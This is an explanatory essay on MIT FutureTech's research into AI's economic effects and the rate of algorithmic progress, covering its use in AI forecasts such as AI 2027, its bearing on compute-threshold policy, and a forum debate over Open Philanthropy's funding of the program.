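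A language model resembles the shared system in the 88% scenario. One company pays to train it and spreads the cost over millions of customers, so a small bakery can use it without a $1.8 million engineering project. Svanberg and colleagues had already noted that language skills seem to carry over between tasks better than visual ones, and that firms often have plenty of text for adapting a model. Firms still need some customization, for example to teach a model about their own products, but the fixed cost is so much lower that the quality of the work matters more.

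In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues tested that quality on 6,648 tasks from the same occupational database. They used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, and GPT-5 to write realistic examples of them. Then 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 meant a manager would accept the work without edits. After quality checks, 60,845 ratings remained.

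Across all models, 60% of answers were usable as they stood, but only 27% were better than an average worker's. Success rates ranged from about 50% on legal tasks to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only the text-based part of the job. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

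The title refers to two ways in which AI might spread through work. In a crashing wave, AI almost always fails at tasks above a certain length, and a small improvement suddenly makes many of them feasible. In a rising tide, AI has some success at tasks of every length and improves on all of them together. Mertens and colleagues tell the two apart by how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

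logit(success) = α + β × log₁₀(task length)

A strongly negative β means a crashing wave. In the survey, β was −0.27, so if AI succeeded at 60% of tasks of one length, it would succeed at about 53% of tasks ten times as long. METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI can complete, had found a β of −1.08 on mostly software tasks, which would lower success from 60% to about 34% for the same increase in length. Newer models in the survey improved by about the same amount at every task length, which also fits a rising tide.

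Mertens and colleagues forecast in July 2026 that, if the trend continues, the best models will do most of these tasks at a minimally sufficient level 88–97% of the time by 2030. They consider this an upper bound because growth in compute and improvements in algorithms may slow. Open Philanthropy and an unnamed technology company funded the study, so the grants helped make it possible. Naming the company would be better, given how favorable the results are to AI.

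The ratings probably make AI look more useful than it would be in an ordinary workplace. Each task came as a short description that included all the necessary information, but long projects are hard largely because workers have to find that information, work with files and deal with other people. Leaving out this work may also have made long tasks look more like short ones, which could explain part of the flat curve. Raters judged only the finished text and may have missed mistakes that would show up later. The researchers could directly verify work experience for only some participants, although those participants' ratings were similar to the rest.

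### The cost of checking

In *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, Damian Saccocio, who coordinates FutureTech's partnerships, and Thompson (2026) concluded in November that firms will adopt AI when its full cost per task, including review and correction, is lower than a person's. They estimated that about two-thirds of the best models' output is usable as is. A firm usually doesn't know in advance which third will fail, so it has to pay someone to check the output.

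Suppose checking an AI's answer takes half as long as doing the task, and a worker redoes every answer that fails. If the AI gets two-thirds of the answers right, the worker spends 50% + 33% = 83% of the original time, so the firm saves only a sixth of the worker's time. At 95% success it saves 45%. It can't save more than half unless it leaves some of the work unchecked.

Making AI more reliable is also expensive. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) returned to computer vision and let firms choose how accurate a system to buy. Because of diminishing returns, going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost many times more than reaching good accuracy. The cheapest choice was often to automate part of a task and leave the rest to a person. Individual firms would save about 11% of the wages for vision tasks this way. That is less than the earlier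 23%, even though firms now have more options, so the difference must come from new cost estimates or from counting only the labor that AI replaces.

Partial automation can raise or lower a worker's pay. Thompson and Saccocio point out that taxi drivers' wages fell when satellite navigation replaced their knowledge of the streets, while proofreaders' wages rose when software took over routine checks and left them the harder work.

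If a firm already spends more on checking a language model's answers than on producing them, a further tenfold fall in token prices would have little effect on whether the model is cheaper than a worker.

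## How the work entered AI forecasts and policy, and the dispute over its value

Forecasters have mainly used the research on algorithms for its estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. They multiply this rate by the growth in training compute to project effective compute, then estimate what a model with that much effective compute could do. If a company trains its next model with ten times the compute and its methods have become three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 30-fold.

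Open Philanthropy's staff were already using compute and algorithmic progress to forecast AI when the grants began. In 2020, staff member Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train the equivalent of a human brain, counting better algorithms as additional compute. Her median date for artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a person, was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Open Philanthropy also published Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how AI might speed up its own development. Both models needed an estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, and wanting a better one may partly explain Open Philanthropy's interest in Thompson's work.

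### The rates in use

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, takes its rate of 3× a year directly from Ho and colleagues. The paper asks whether AI systems that help with AI research could keep accelerating progress without any growth in staff or compute. In the model, this happens if

(return to research) × (research gain per unit of capability) × (capability gain from better algorithms) > 1

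The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the ratio is 1. They use Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to put the last term at about 6.5. The middle term, the gain in AI research productivity from each extra point on the index, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9%, based on Anthropic engineers' reports of a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun.

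Changing only the rate, from 3× to FutureTech's 2.1× a year, raises the threshold from 15% to about 23%. But Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate by Ho of 10× a year for the entire training process, including the stages after pretraining. That rate would lower the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% estimate would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, algorithmic efficiency depends on investment in software research rather than simply following a past trend. Higher efficiency increases effective compute, which determines how many tasks AI can automate. Users can change how much efficiency the investment yields. Four of the model's developers (Besiroglu, Erdil, Ho and Sevilla) had also worked with Thompson on the study of language models. They acknowledge that GATE treats algorithmic progress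 as one-dimensional and can't capture gains that vary with scale.

The link to AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years, is looser. Its co-author Eli Lifland wrote *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) as rough notes for updating the scenario's timelines. He lists Ho and colleagues' estimate that software progress is 2.5–2.8× a year among many others, and his overall estimate is about 4×. He raises this to 6.3× because he thinks none of the estimates include gains that grow with compute, such as the move from LSTMs to transformers. With compute growing 4.5× a year, effective compute would grow about 28-fold annually.

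Lifland was highly uncertain about the size of that adjustment, and FutureTech's experiments half a year later give some reason to doubt it. Ho and colleagues' estimate probably already includes some of the gains that Lifland added, because the models in their study used more compute over time.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, gives a much higher figure. MIRI looked at the least compute anyone had used to reach each level of capability. By this measure, the compute needed to match an existing model halves every two months. The measure is useful for predicting when smaller developers will catch up, but it can include gains from training a small model on a stronger one's output. Lifland excludes those gains because they don't help the company that is building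 the strongest model.

### What happens if compute stops growing

Suppose a company's training compute grows 4.1× a year, the trend Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. The usual assumption is that algorithms improve 2.83× a year whatever happens to compute. In FutureTech's reconstruction, algorithms improve 2.1× a year while compute grows. If compute stops growing, this example includes only the gains that don't depend on scale.

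| Effective compute after four years | Usual assumption | FutureTech's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 4.1× a year | 18,000× | 5,500× |
| Compute stops growing | 64× | 1.4× |

The figures in the first row differ by a factor of about 3.3, which is only half a year of progress at these growth rates, and few AI forecasts are precise enough for that difference to matter.

If compute stops growing, the usual assumption still gives gains of 2.83× a year, or 64× over four years. The scale-invariant gains in the reconstruction were 2.6× over eleven years, about 9% a year, so four more years would add only 1.4×. At the pace each assumption implies while compute grows, the 64× gain equals about 20 months of progress and the 1.4× gain about two months.

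Forecasters expect growth in compute to slow. Lifland expects it to fall from 4.5× a year to 1.55× between 2028 and 2031. In *Takeoff Forecast*, written for AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that training compute would stop growing after AI became a superhuman coder. They thought human researchers alone would then need about four years to produce an AI that matched the best AI researchers, another 19 to greatly surpass them, and 95 more to reach superintelligence. With AI speeding up the research, first by a factor of 5 and eventually by 2,000, their median estimate for the whole sequence was about a year. They said the forecast relied substantially on intuition. If most algorithmic gains need more training compute, this is the part of AI 2027 that would be weakened most.

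The 1.4× figure is probably too low, though. It assumes nobody invents anything as important as the transformer. Such an invention would help even a company whose compute was fixed. The figure also leaves out better data and improvements after pretraining.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T, so capability can't exceed T² without more compute. But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because growing compute made those algorithms the ones worth finding. If compute were fixed, researchers, or AI systems doing research, would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. FutureTech's data come from a period of rapid growth in compute, so they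 don't measure how well that search would work.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take a middle position. In their model, halving compute growth also halves growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. This implies that algorithmic progress slows along with compute, since otherwise growth in task length would fall by less than half. They estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year, consistent with Ho and colleagues. They found nearly the same relationship between compute and task length in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. This doesn't rule out scale-dependent gains, because both families are transformers.

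### How much compute a new idea needs

Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute would make new algorithms both harder to discover and less useful. Researchers with little compute might abandon an important idea if it looks unimpressive in a small experiment.

Barnett (2025), a researcher at MIRI, found in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that many algorithmic innovations needed surprisingly little compute. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and added up the compute that the original papers had used. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. About half would also have been possible with only eight H100 AI chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training compute because they made an existing calculation more efficient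 without changing its result. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips were unlikely to do so in rival countries.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Barnett counts every innovation equally, but in FutureTech's reconstruction two changes account for most of the progress. Losing half the innovations could therefore make little difference or a huge one, depending on which ones were lost. Barnett also measures only the compute used to develop an idea, whereas FutureTech's main result concerns the compute needed to benefit from it. A country under a strict compute cap could have invented the transformer but gained much less from it than a country without a cap.

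Barnett and FutureTech disagree about how much compute it takes to discover algorithmic advances, and the two big ones, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, support opposite sides. The original transformer experiments count against FutureTech's argument, because they took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs on a single machine with eight graphics processors, whose combined speed was around 1% of Barnett's cap of eight H100s. The Chinchilla correction supports FutureTech's argument, because Kaplan and colleagues had reached the wrong advice partly by studying models that were too small.

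Several of Barnett's caveats also favor FutureTech. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and later teams often used far more compute to check that an idea still worked at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes advances that help only with a lot of compute and can hurt small models, so a researcher under a compute cap would have little reason to pursue them. The compute used to develop new innovations has also been growing about 2.5× a year. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will need about 10²⁴ FLOPs, not counting those that need almost none, and caps that would have had little effect in the past could have a much larger one by then. But researchers under a cap would probably use their compute more carefully than Barnett's count assumes.

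DeepSeek-V3 is a useful example of how much a company can do with limited hardware. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that its training took 2.8 million hours of processor time, compared with 30.8 million on better chips for a Llama model that performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. Even if the numbers are accurate, the training run was still large, so it is weak evidence of what would happen under Barnett's caps.

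### AI as a tool for research

Better AI could also speed up research in other fields. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated how much, with funding from Open Philanthropy. They began by asking how strongly progress in deep learning depends on computing equipment and how strongly on researchers' skill:

progress ∝ compute^β × skill^γ

They fitted this to 136 models from two computer-vision benchmarks. To measure skill, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal quality from the authors' records. Their combined estimates were 0.145–0.176 for β and 0.278–0.298 for γ. A firm that spent its research budget efficiently would then put β/(β + γ), or a little over a third, into compute. In most US science and engineering, equipment accounts for less than a fifth of research spending.

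Research that relies more on computing can speed up economic growth because firms can add computers much faster than they can add scientists. More equipment makes each scientist more productive, which makes the economy grow faster and pays for more equipment. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that if all research came to depend on compute as much as computer vision does, US productivity would grow by 2.1–2.4% a year, 1.7 to 2 times the average since 1948.

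The growth estimate may not apply to many sciences, which lack the plentiful labelled data that computer vision had. It also varies by benchmark, from 1.6–1.8% for image classification alone to 3.1–3.9% for object detection, which had only 40 models. The gain also depends on research labs being able to keep adding compute. The journal *Research Policy* published the paper in 2024, and later studies that cite it include *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026).

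### Use in policy

The measured rate is most clearly relevant to policy in arguments about compute thresholds, rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Barnett explains why such rules may stop working by citing Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls about 3× a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOPs to train today would take about 10²⁴ in four years, and a fixed threshold could miss it. FutureTech's later result suggests the problem is less severe for small developers, who would benefit less from new algorithms. It also gives regulators a reason to think that limiting compute would slow algorithmic progress.

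There is less evidence that governments have used the research. Peter Slattery, who has worked at MIT FutureTech, said in 2024 that policy documents cited its work widely, and gave that year's *Economic Report of the President* as an example. FutureTech reports that the US House of Representatives' bipartisan task force on artificial intelligence cited FutureTech research in its policy recommendations. Neither Slattery nor FutureTech, in its brief notice, specified which study the officials had cited or for what claim. The citations suggest that FutureTech's work reaches people who write policy, but not that it changed what they recommended.

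### The argument over $16.7 million

Slattery was replying to a critic on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Many effective altruists follow Open Philanthropy's grants closely. The critic had read most of the group's research and couldn't see why it deserved the $16.7 million Open Philanthropy had recommended by then. The critic singled out *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* and a 2024 paper on the cost of computer-vision systems, and called the second irrelevant to existential risk.

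Slattery disclosed his ties to FutureTech and replied that the grants had not funded either paper. Another commenter pointed out that neither paper acknowledged Open Philanthropy. That objection was fair, but it also applies to some of the defenders' evidence. The study of algorithmic progress in language models, which the same commenter recommended, names no funder. The critic replied that this study was really Epoch AI's work, since Epoch AI listed Thompson as a "guest author", but others took the label to mean only that he worked elsewhere. A better example from the commenter's list was *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, which acknowledges Open Philanthropy and had been available since 2022.

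Slattery also said that these were not "AI safety" grants, because they paid for research on trends that matter to safety and to much else. That describes the research accurately, but Open Philanthropy had filed the grants under potential risks from advanced AI, so the critic could reasonably ask how they would reduce those risks. The answer is clearer now than in 2024. A central question for people worried about catastrophe is whether software alone could produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and FutureTech's experiments on scale bear directly on it. The cost studies are still much less relevant to that concern.

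The argument that results take time has held up fairly well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* came out more than three and a half years after the largest grant, and the survey of AI's performance on text-based work followed in 2026. Both acknowledge Open Philanthropy, and anyone judging the grants in 2024 would have missed them.

The defenders had no good explanation for the size of the grants. One commenter thought that risk-taking might justify the first grant but not the next two. Another considered *Beyond AI Exposure* one of the ten best recent papers on the economics of AI, and had once applied for an internship at FutureTech, but was still surprised by the amount because economics research is usually cheap. Slattery mentioned promising projects that he couldn't discuss, so readers couldn't check his claim. Nothing published since explains the amount either. The experiments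 behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* were small, so computing costs for work like this can't account for much of the money. Open Philanthropy was evidently satisfied, since it recommended a fourth award in January 2025.

The critic also compared FutureTech with Epoch AI, which had received $9.1 million from Open Philanthropy and, in the critic's view, produced better and more widely used work. Judging by what forecasters use, FutureTech still looks weaker. Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's measure of capabilities and its data on the growth of staff and computing capacity, and Lifland's notes also draw heavily on its data. FutureTech used Epoch AI's benchmark results to study falling prices. But the two groups have worked together, and Thompson has advised Epoch AI, so some of the credit is hard to divide.

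Slattery's last main argument was that research has more influence when it comes from respected academics. The commenter who praised *Beyond AI Exposure* similarly predicted that expert forecasters would learn little from it, but that economists, journalists and policymakers would learn more. But for FutureTech's research as a whole, the uses that are easiest to trace are by forecasters, who have put its estimates of algorithmic progress into their models or disputed them in detail. Its known effect on policymakers consists of a few citations.
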